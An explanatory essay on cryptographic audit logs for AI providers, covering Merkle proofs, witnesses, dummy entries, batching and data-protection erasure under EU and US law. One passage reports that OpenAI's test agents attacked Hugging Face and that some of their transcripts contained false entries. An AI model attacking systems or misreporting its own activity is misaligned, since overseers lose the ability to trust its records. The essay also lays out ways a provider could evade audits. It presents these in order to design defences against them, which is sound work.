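Kamimura leaves it to auditors, not transparency services, to apply the rule. Auditors need every entry for the period, so a provider that hands over only a selection prevents the check. In the October revision, Kamimura claims only that logging attempts first makes gaps among registered attempts detectable, whereas the previous revision stated that it "prevents" selective logging.

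### Requests that are not in the log

Kamimura acknowledges that the format cannot detect a request the provider never logged, because such a request leaves no unmatched entry. Secure hardware might help, but Kamimura warns that it alone does not establish that the provider logged every request.

Evidence from outside the log can expose some omissions. If xAI had kept a committed log, the Reuters reporters could have asked for an inclusion proof for each of their 98 requests to Grok. Running 300 such tests would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that left out 1 per cent of its requests at random. If the provider left out only one kind of request, the tests would have to use that kind of request and, as in Guo and colleagues' audits, look like ordinary traffic.

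Comparing a log with public totals is a cruder check for missing records. Conger and colleagues counted 4.4 million Grok images on X from a nine-day period. A log with only two million GENERATE entries for those days would be incomplete, unless single requests often produced several images.

Removing an attempt together with its outcome is easier to detect, as long as the provider has already committed to the whole set. In the example, ten requests make 20 entries. If the provider has published a Merkle root over all 20, the remaining 18 will not match it. IETF's *CPP Core* (2026), a draft in the same family of formats as Kamimura's, adds a check on the count. The provider seals the number of events in a batch, and the auditor must compare that number with the size of the tree. Neither check detects the removal if the provider deletes both entries before committing to the batch.

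### Records that were false when written

An entry can be present, matched and unaltered but still wrong. The IETF's specification of SCITT, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), notes that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft design for logs that stay on the provider's own computers, warns that even with outside witnesses, an auditor can end up with "a perfectly witnessed set of false records".

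In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That summer, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no sign of redaction, but had to rely on OpenAI's word. Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and an estimated 7 per cent or more contained entries that misstated what had happened. The false entries they found were small and obvious, and they did not attribute them to OpenAI's staff.

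Commitments made during the runs would have let the investigators check for themselves whether entries were changed later. An unchanged entry would have passed this check whether or not it was accurate.

An auditor needs a second source to find a false entry. Users can supply one for prompts and answers if they kept their own copies or, in Xing and colleagues' system, signed the conversation. But nobody outside the provider has a copy of the filter level, so an auditor who doubts it has to test the system or ask for a proof that the committed filter produced the recorded result.

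### Showing that a log has only grown

A provider needs to publish a new root when new records arrive. The new root looks nothing like the old one, so an auditor needs evidence that the earlier records are still there. An append-only proof, also called a consistency proof, provides that evidence.

Suppose a log had four records yesterday, with root R<sub>4</sub>, and has six today, with root R<sub>6</sub>:

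1. The provider hashes the two new records, then hashes the results together to get N.
2. It computes today's root as R<sub>6</sub> = H(R<sub>4</sub>, N) and publishes it.
3. It gives the auditor N.
4. The auditor, who kept R<sub>4</sub> from yesterday, hashes R<sub>4</sub> and N together and compares the result with R<sub>6</sub>.

If the provider had changed, deleted or reordered any of the first four records, they would no longer produce R<sub>4</sub>, and the comparison would fail. The auditor sees none of the records. This example needs unusually few hashes because four is a power of two, but about 20 are enough for a log of a million records.

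Mih's design uses a variant of the Merkle tree, the Merkle Mountain Range, which keeps the records in a row of complete trees. Six records would form a tree of four and a tree of two. The provider never has to rearrange old records to add new ones, which suits a system that logs continuously.

An append-only proof only helps someone who kept an earlier root. Someone who first downloads the root after a scandal has nothing to compare it with. The provider can also maintain two logs, one recording that a filter was strict and the other that it was off, and each will keep passing its own append-only checks.

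### Witnesses and conflicting logs

A witness is a party independent of the provider that stores a log's roots for everyone else. When a new root arrives, the witness checks the append-only proof against the last root it accepted and, if the proof is valid, adds its signature, called a cosignature. Mih requires a witness to refuse a root that does not follow from the previous one and to treat the failure as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry.

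According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to establish that a log is append-only, but not to rule out conflicting logs (called split views or equivocation). As a 2022 message on Sigsum's mailing list put it, a cosignature doesn't mean that there are no split views, "just that none has been presented to the witness". The provider may have shown the witness one log and a regulator another.

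The usual remedy is to require signatures from a majority of a fixed group of witnesses. With 15 witnesses, readers might accept a root only if eight have signed it. Two conflicting logs would then need 16 signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse. If readers required ten signatures, at least five witnesses would have to sign both. The specification *tlog cosignature* describes readers checking such a quorum before they trust an inclusion proof.

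When transparency.dev described the network, it counted fifteen ArmoredWitness devices, small computers dedicated to witnessing, in the hands of custodians. One team, TrustFabric, was behind all of them, and transparency.dev acknowledged that the network needed more independent operators. Its witness page lists test witnesses but describes its production witness as still in preparation. A provider could try out witnessing with these today, but a court might reasonably want witnesses that do not all depend on one team.

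Readers can also compare roots directly. If two auditors hold different roots for the same log at the same size, both signed by its operator, they can show the pair to anyone as evidence of a conflict. Kamimura suggests comparing roots in this way, registering records at several transparency services, and copying roots to public ledgers.

SCITT allows a provider to register the same signed statement with several services and collect a receipt from each, so the record remains provable if one service closes or colludes with the provider. Birkholz and colleagues require every service to keep an append-only log and show everyone the same sequence, but they leave the security of the particular data structure to other specifications.

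Several receipts for one record don't make the log complete, because a provider can still choose which records to submit. The SCITT architecture advises readers to reject any signed statement that has no receipt from a service they trust. This would stop a provider from responding to a scandal with a record of a refusal that it had never registered, but it would not reveal an inconvenient record that the provider had never submitted.

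Witnesses have a similar limit. They receive only the roots, so they cannot tell whether a particular request is in the log. The provider, or someone else who kept a copy, has to supply the record and its inclusion proof.

### What a complete log tells strangers

The more completely a provider logs its requests, the more accurately the number of entries reflects its volume of business. Each of Mih's published roots comes in a signed statement called a checkpoint, which includes the number of entries. Suppose a log in Kamimura's format has 800,000 entries at nine o'clock and 920,000 at ten. Each completed request adds two entries, so people sent about 60,000 requests in that hour. A competitor who collected the hourly figures for a year could chart the provider's growth, busiest days and outages.

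Individual entries reveal more. Kamimura warns that times show patterns of activity, session identifiers link requests, and model names show which systems people use. For example, a log might show a session with 14 attempts between 2.10 and 3.40 in the morning, and that the system refused the last three under the draft's category for self-harm. The log contains only hashes of the prompts and no name, but someone who lives with the user and knows who was awake then might still recognise the session.

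Deleting the time field would not solve this. Kamimura recommends giving each entry a UUIDv7 identifier, which itself begins with the time in milliseconds. Deleting the field would also leave the entries in order. Birkholz and colleagues describe a related problem in software supply chains, where someone who compared a transparency service's data with neighbouring databases could learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products.

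Salting the fields does not prevent this, because the information is in the number and timing of the entries. Kamimura recommends access controls, which keep strangers from seeing the log but also exclude members of the public who might notice a gap in it.

### Dummy records and fixed intervals

Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI until 2024, hosted a public online exchange about whether AI companies should publish hashes of their agents' runs. One concern was that the hashes might reveal information the companies wanted to keep private. The only such information one participant could think of was the number of runs. The participant suggested that a company could hide this number by mixing in hashes of random strings or by publishing one commitment every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened.

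The reply was that a company could probably obscure the signal, but that the total number of runs, and its trend, would show how much AI labour the company was using. A dip at night or at weekends would suggest how closely employees had to supervise the agents. Two further worries were that something nobody had anticipated would be revealed and that hash functions would fail. Companies try hard to stop rivals from training models on their models' outputs, so a public collection of hashed runs could become a valuable target.

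If a hash function failed, long transcripts would be at less risk than short, guessable entries. A 32-byte digest cannot contain a text of thousands of words, so someone who could reverse the function would find countless texts that fit. A commitment whose hiding does not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power would protect the short entries as well.

Volume is harder to hide. Suppose a company's agents make 60,000 runs an hour by day and 10,000 at night, and the company adds a random number of dummies, up to 20,000 an hour. Outsiders would see between 60,000 and 80,000 hashes an hour by day and between 10,000 and 30,000 at night, so the nightly dip would still be visible. To hide it, the company would have to add enough dummies to bring every hour to the same total, such as 70,000. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up only about 54 megabytes a day. But if the agents ever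 made more than 70,000 runs in an hour, the company would have to delay some commitments or raise the total, and raising it would reveal the growth.

Dummies also let a dishonest provider dismiss an awkward record as a dummy. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the provider to open dummies on request, because binding stops it from opening a real record as a dummy. The provider would therefore have to keep the random strings, and any entry it could not open should count as a failure, as in Karamuk and colleagues' spot checks.

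Mih requires providers that publish checkpoints to declare the longest gap between them, so that witnesses notice when one is missing. Publishing at fixed intervals hides little on its own, because each checkpoint gives the log's size in plain numbers, and a reader can subtract one size from the next to find how many entries were added. Mih permits padding the log with dummy entries but doesn't define how to do it.

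The 50-millisecond proposal avoids this by also hiding the log's size. Each published value would commit to the current state of a private log without showing whether anything had been added. After an incident, the company would disclose the relevant entries with a zero-knowledge proof that they had been in the log and that the log had only grown. The participant cited ChatGPT for the view that this was feasible, and nobody in the exchange had built it. An ordinary witness could not check these values, because the usual append-only proof depends on the log's earlier and later sizes. Unless the company supplied a zero-knowledge proof with each value, a deletion would be discovered only when somebody next demanded a proof.

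### What batching gives up

A provider can reveal less by publishing roots less often. If it publishes one root a day, at midnight, outsiders can see the day's total but not which hours were busy. Publishing less often also weakens the evidence of when the provider wrote each record, because the provider can still change a record, including its time, until someone outside receives the root.

The example record carries the time 09:41:07. How long the provider could still change it depends on the schedule:

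| A root every | Roots per day | Time left to change the example record | What the log's size reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 1,728,000 | Less than 0.05 seconds | The timing of almost every request |
| Minute | 1,440 | 53 seconds | Traffic minute by minute |
| Hour | 24 | About 19 minutes | Busy and quiet hours |
| Day, at midnight | 1 | More than 14 hours | The day's total |

Mih adds the time a witness takes to respond, so the first row would be longer in practice. Kamimura considers batches acceptable for audits in which exact times do not matter. A daily root would be enough to show which filter policy a provider claimed to be using last month. It would be much less useful if a scandal broke at noon, because the provider could alter that morning's records until midnight.

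Batching also lets a provider choose which records to include. Mih recommends adding each entry when the system produces it, because a provider that assembles its log at the end of the period can leave out records and no later check will detect the omission. Even then, entries added after the last witnessed checkpoint are no better protected than those in an ordinary log file.

A provider could send a root to several witnesses every minute but publish only one root a day. The public would see daily totals, and the provider could later use a witness's timestamped signature to show that a record existed by a particular minute. The witnesses would learn the traffic pattern, so the provider would have to trust them to keep it confidential.

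## Erasing personal data after a commitment has been published

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to erasure in many situations. But if a provider removes a record from its log's Merkle tree, the root changes, and any independent witnesses will treat the change as tampering, even if the person who wrote the prompt asked for the removal.

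The provider can avoid this conflict because the tree needs only hashes. It can delete a record's text and salts, keep the leaf hashes, and still produce proofs for everybody else's records. How much the remaining hashes reveal depends on how the provider computed them.

### Retention periods

The provider may also have a duty to keep the record. Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Financial institutions keep these logs under the record-keeping rules for their industry.

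The July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex did not change the six-month minimum. Both duties start with the logging requirement, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The image generator in the example record is probably not high-risk, so the six-month minimum would not apply to it.

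The AI Act and the GDPR each make an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless otherwise provided in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure while EU or national law obliges it to keep the data. If a job applicant used a hiring system in January 2028 and asked for erasure in March, the provider would probably keep the record until July, but a court might have to decide whether that was lawful.

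After that, the provider would need another reason to keep the record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, states in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that companies must erase personal data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended. They cannot excuse a failure to do so by saying that their technology makes deletion impossible.

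The July amendments also allow the Commission's AI Office to order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the AI Act. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. A provider therefore has to be able to pause its deletions.

### Destroying the opening

Suppose the provider of the example record has salted each field separately and wants to erase the personal ones. It takes four steps:

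1. It deletes the prompt, the output and the user identifier from its databases and backups.
2. It deletes the salts for those three fields and asks anyone else who holds copies, such as an escrow agent, to do the same.
3. It keeps the three leaf hashes, so that the record still leads to the published root.
4. It adds an entry to the log stating which fields it erased and when.

The scheme that the provider chose when it made the record determines how well this works. For the eight-digit user identifier:

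| Commitment | What a reader can learn after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Plain hash | The identifier, after at most 100 million tries, as before |
| Keyed hash, one key for the log | The identifier, if the reader has the key |
| Salted hash, every copy of the salt gone | Nothing, as long as the salt was long and random and the hash function stays secure |
| Pedersen commitment, every copy of r gone | Nothing, with any amount of computing power |

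Deleting the data behind a plain hash achieves little, because anyone who has the hash can still check guesses against it. Publishing only the root does not fully solve this, since auditors receive leaf hashes in the proofs for neighbouring fields and records.

The provider could destroy the key of a keyed hash, but it could then no longer prove anything about the other records that used the same key. A salt belongs to one field of one record, so destroying it affects nothing else.

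#### What can survive

Destroying salts does not erase fields that the provider logged in readable form. In Kamimura's format for refusals, these include the time, the session identifier and the risk category. A record that the system refused a request about self-harm at 3.40 a.m. would therefore stay in the log after the prompt's hash had become useless. The EDPB warns that event logs and similar metadata can be personal data if they help to identify someone. A provider that expects erasure requests should put these fields in salted leaves too.

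Published totals can also undo an erasure. In the toy log of three Pedersen commitments, the provider proved that the system had refused two requests by revealing the total of the flags, 2, and the total of the random numbers, 10. Suppose it destroys the opening of record 1 and later opens record 2 (flag 0, random number 3) and record 3 (flag 1, random number 2). Anyone can subtract these values from the totals to get a flag of 1 and a random number of 5, which is the destroyed opening. In a log of a million records, recovering one opening this way would require all the others, but a provider that publishes totals for small groups should take care.

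Outsiders cannot confirm that a provider has destroyed every copy of a salt. A regulator can inspect the provider's systems, but an employee might have kept a backup. Auditors who have already received an opening can still prove what the record said if they keep the text and the salt, although the GDPR generally requires the provider to tell them about the erasure.

### What the auditor loses

After erasure, an auditor can still see that a record existed and where it was in the log, but can no longer check the erased fields. If someone produces a screenshot of the prompt, neither the provider nor the user can show that it matches the commitment. A user who might want to sue should therefore ask for a copy of the text and its salts before requesting erasure.

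A dishonest provider could use privacy as an excuse to destroy evidence of a failed safeguard. Separate salts for each field reduce this risk because they let the provider erase the prompt and the identifier but keep the opening for the filter level. If the provider also erased the filter level, the auditor could ask why, since "strict" on its own contains no information about the user.

The provider can also prove facts about a record before erasing it. A zero-knowledge proof that the risk score reached the threshold remains valid after erasure, because the auditor checks it using only public values. But the provider has to decide in advance which facts will matter, since nobody can prove new ones once the data is erased.

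Auditors could instead check a random sample of records each month, before the provider's usual deletion date, and sign the results. They could also compare the number of erasures with the number in earlier months. If users normally ask a provider to erase one record in 1,000, and the provider erased one in ten from the week of a scandal, the log entries from step 4 would show the jump, but not whether users had requested the erasures.

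### One secret per person

A person who has used a chatbot 5,000 times, with six fields per record, has 30,000 salts spread over databases and backups. The provider could instead derive them all from one secret, as Farley's draft allows:

salt = HMAC(s, record number and field name),

where s is a random secret that the provider draws for that person alone. To erase everything, the provider deletes the texts and the 32 bytes of s. For ten million users, the secrets take up 320 megabytes, so the provider can keep them in a few well-protected places, away from its ordinary backups.

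The secrets must be independent of one another. If the provider computed each s from a company-wide key and the user identifier, it could recompute s after deleting it. The deletion would then have no effect until the provider also destroyed the company-wide key, which would make every other user's records impossible to check.

A single secret per person also doesn't allow partial erasure, which many requests require. The user may want to erase one conversation and keep the rest, or the provider may have to keep the last six months of records. The request may also come from someone other than the user. In the example record, the prompt is about the user's neighbour, who could ask the provider to erase it without having any claim over the user's other chats.

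A tree of secrets solves this. The provider derives two secrets from s, two more from each of those, and so on until there is one for each record. To erase a single record, it does the following:

1. It follows the path from s down to the record's secret.
2. At each level, it saves the secret that branches off the path.
3. It destroys s and every other secret on the path.

The saved secrets are enough to recompute the salts of all the other records, but not the erased record's. For a million records, the provider has to save 20 secrets, or 640 bytes. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published the underlying construction in 1986. A provider could arrange the tree so that each branch covers a month, and then erase old records on schedule by destroying one branch at a time.

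### What European authorities say

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, published early guidance in 2018, *Solutions for a responsible use of the blockchain in the context of personal data*. A blockchain is a log that many computers keep jointly, and is as hard to edit as a witnessed log. The CNIL advised companies that need to put personal data on a blockchain to use a commitment if possible, and otherwise a keyed hash or encryption. It accepted a plain hash only as a last resort, when the purpose justified it and the remaining risks were acceptable.

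The CNIL wrote that destroying the secret part of a commitment, or the key of a keyed hash, makes the data practically inaccessible and so comes closer to the effects of erasure. It did not say that this is legally the same as erasure.

The EDPB's blockchain guidelines go further. The final version, adopted on 7 July 2026, differs little from the April 2025 draft, according to Slaughter and May. It treats the main methods as follows:

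- Plain hashes are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain.
- Salted and keyed hashes are still personal data while the salt or key exists. After its deletion, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", provided that the salt was well chosen, nobody leaked it and the algorithm remains unbroken.
- If a commitment is perfectly hiding and the company has deleted both the data and the opening, what remains on the blockchain is "useless". Nobody can recover the original data from it or recognise it.

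Cryptographers regard a salted hash as a kind of commitment, but the EDPB lists the two separately. Its most confident statement covers only perfectly hiding schemes, which include Pedersen commitments but not salted SHA-256.

Elsewhere in the guidelines, the EDPB accepts that a company can answer an erasure request by making the data anonymous. What stays on the blockchain must not identify the person directly, and the company must erase any other data that could reasonably be used to identify them. This would support destroying salts, but the EDPB also advises against recording "hashed data" on a blockchain because it is so difficult to erase. The EDPB doesn't distinguish plain hashes from salted ones in that passage, and the advice is hard to reconcile with its earlier recommendation to use keyed hashes or commitments as proof that data existed.

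The guidelines apply only partly to blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself, and a provider's own Merkle tree may not count as a blockchain. The EDPB says its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data. The same reasoning probably holds for AI logs, since their entries are just as hard to remove.

### Personal data for whom?

A salted hash might be personal data for the provider, which has the salt, but anonymous for everyone else. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar situation on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people.

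The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the comments were still personal data and that the SRB should have told people it would share them. The General Court, the EU's lower court, partly annulled that decision because the supervisor had not considered whether Deloitte could identify anyone, as an article on Mondaq explains. The Court of Justice then overturned that judgment.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, explains that under the ruling, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the data, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could.

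The provider of an AI log therefore cannot avoid its duties by arguing that the public lacks the salts. As long as the provider holds the salts, the digests are personal data for that provider, and a user can ask for erasure.

It is harder to judge whether the digests are anonymous for the public, because anyone may read them. The EDPB cites a case in which the court assessed an EU press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, who are better than most readers at identifying people. The EDPB also says that the abilities of neighbours, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals may matter. A plain hash of an account number would clearly not be anonymous by this standard.

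A salted hash could also fail to be anonymous if the provider guards its salts badly. In one of the draft's examples, a media company gives a public authority data that only the company can link to people. The authority would not break into the company's servers, but others might, and the company's security is out of date. The data is not anonymous for them, so the company decides to improve its security before testing again.

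Destroying the salts removes that danger, but perhaps not permanently. If somebody finds a way to read old digests, the EDPB would again treat them as personal data, and the organisation that controls them would be responsible for what it does with them. A provider could then do little about copies others had downloaded. The draft also leaves open how anonymisation relates to specific laws that require a company to erase the original data.

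The EDPB's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation date from January 2025, before the ruling. Pseudonymisation means replacing identifying details so that nobody can link the data to a person without extra information, such as a key. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, the draft treats data as personal if the company "or someone else" can link it back to a person. That is stricter than the court's approach, at least for recipients who cannot make the link themselves. In mid-2026 the EDPB's *Guidelines* page still listed the consultation version.

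### The EU definition has not changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing parts of the *EDPS v SRB* ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the EDPB opposed this, and argues that the change would have made it subjective whether data is personal.

The proposal was part of the same package as the AI Act amendments, but lawmakers split the two so that the new AI Act dates could take effect in time. Member states agreed their position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so a provider designing a log now should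 use the existing definition and the court's reading of it.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, although California and several other states give consumers a right to have their data deleted. Federal agencies have mainly considered whether hashed data is anonymous enough to share.

The FTC repeated in 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous, and it has acted on that view. In 2023 it accused the online counselling service BetterHelp of sending users' hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook could match them to its own users. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. Using a new secret salt for each record would prevent such matching, so the FTC's statement does not settle whether a salted hash is anonymous, especially if the salt no longer exists.

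The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, has more specific rules. They apply to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, so they could cover a hospital's chatbot but not most general ones. Guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services published in 2012 describes two ways to remove identifying information from health data:

- The organisation can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including any code derived from information about the patient. The guidance gives a hash without a secret key as an example of a code that still identifies someone, because the recipient could reverse it.
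- An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. The organisation may then share hashed values, provided that it does not disclose the keys to anyone, including the recipients.

The second condition is hard to meet in an audit, because an auditor needs the salt or key to check a value, and the value no longer meets the condition once the auditor has it. A hospital would therefore have to treat the opening as a disclosure of health data, or prove facts about the record without opening the commitment. HIPAA gives patients a right to request corrections but no right to erasure, so the guidance does not cover what happens when a hospital destroys the key.

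### Legal holds

A court can forbid a provider to delete chat logs. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that chats OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

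OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to users, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, but not business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their chats. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

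The GDPR allows companies to refuse erasure if they need the data for legal claims. Its separate exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member state law, so an American court order does not qualify by itself. A European regulator could therefore order a provider with European users to delete data that an American judge has ordered it to keep.

Under such an order, a provider should preserve the salts as well as the chats. If it destroyed the salts, nobody could check the chats against the published commitments, and the court might treat this as destroying evidence. With a tree of secrets, the provider could preserve only the branches the order covers and continue to erase the rest. An order as broad as the one against OpenAI would cover nearly every branch.

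The case also shows how removing identifying details from logs can make them harder to verify. In January 2026 the district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. If OpenAI had published a salted hash of each chat, the edited chats would not have matched their hashes. The publishers could have checked them only if OpenAI had committed to each chat in small pieces, with a separate salt for each piece, so that it could withhold a name and still let them verify the words around it.
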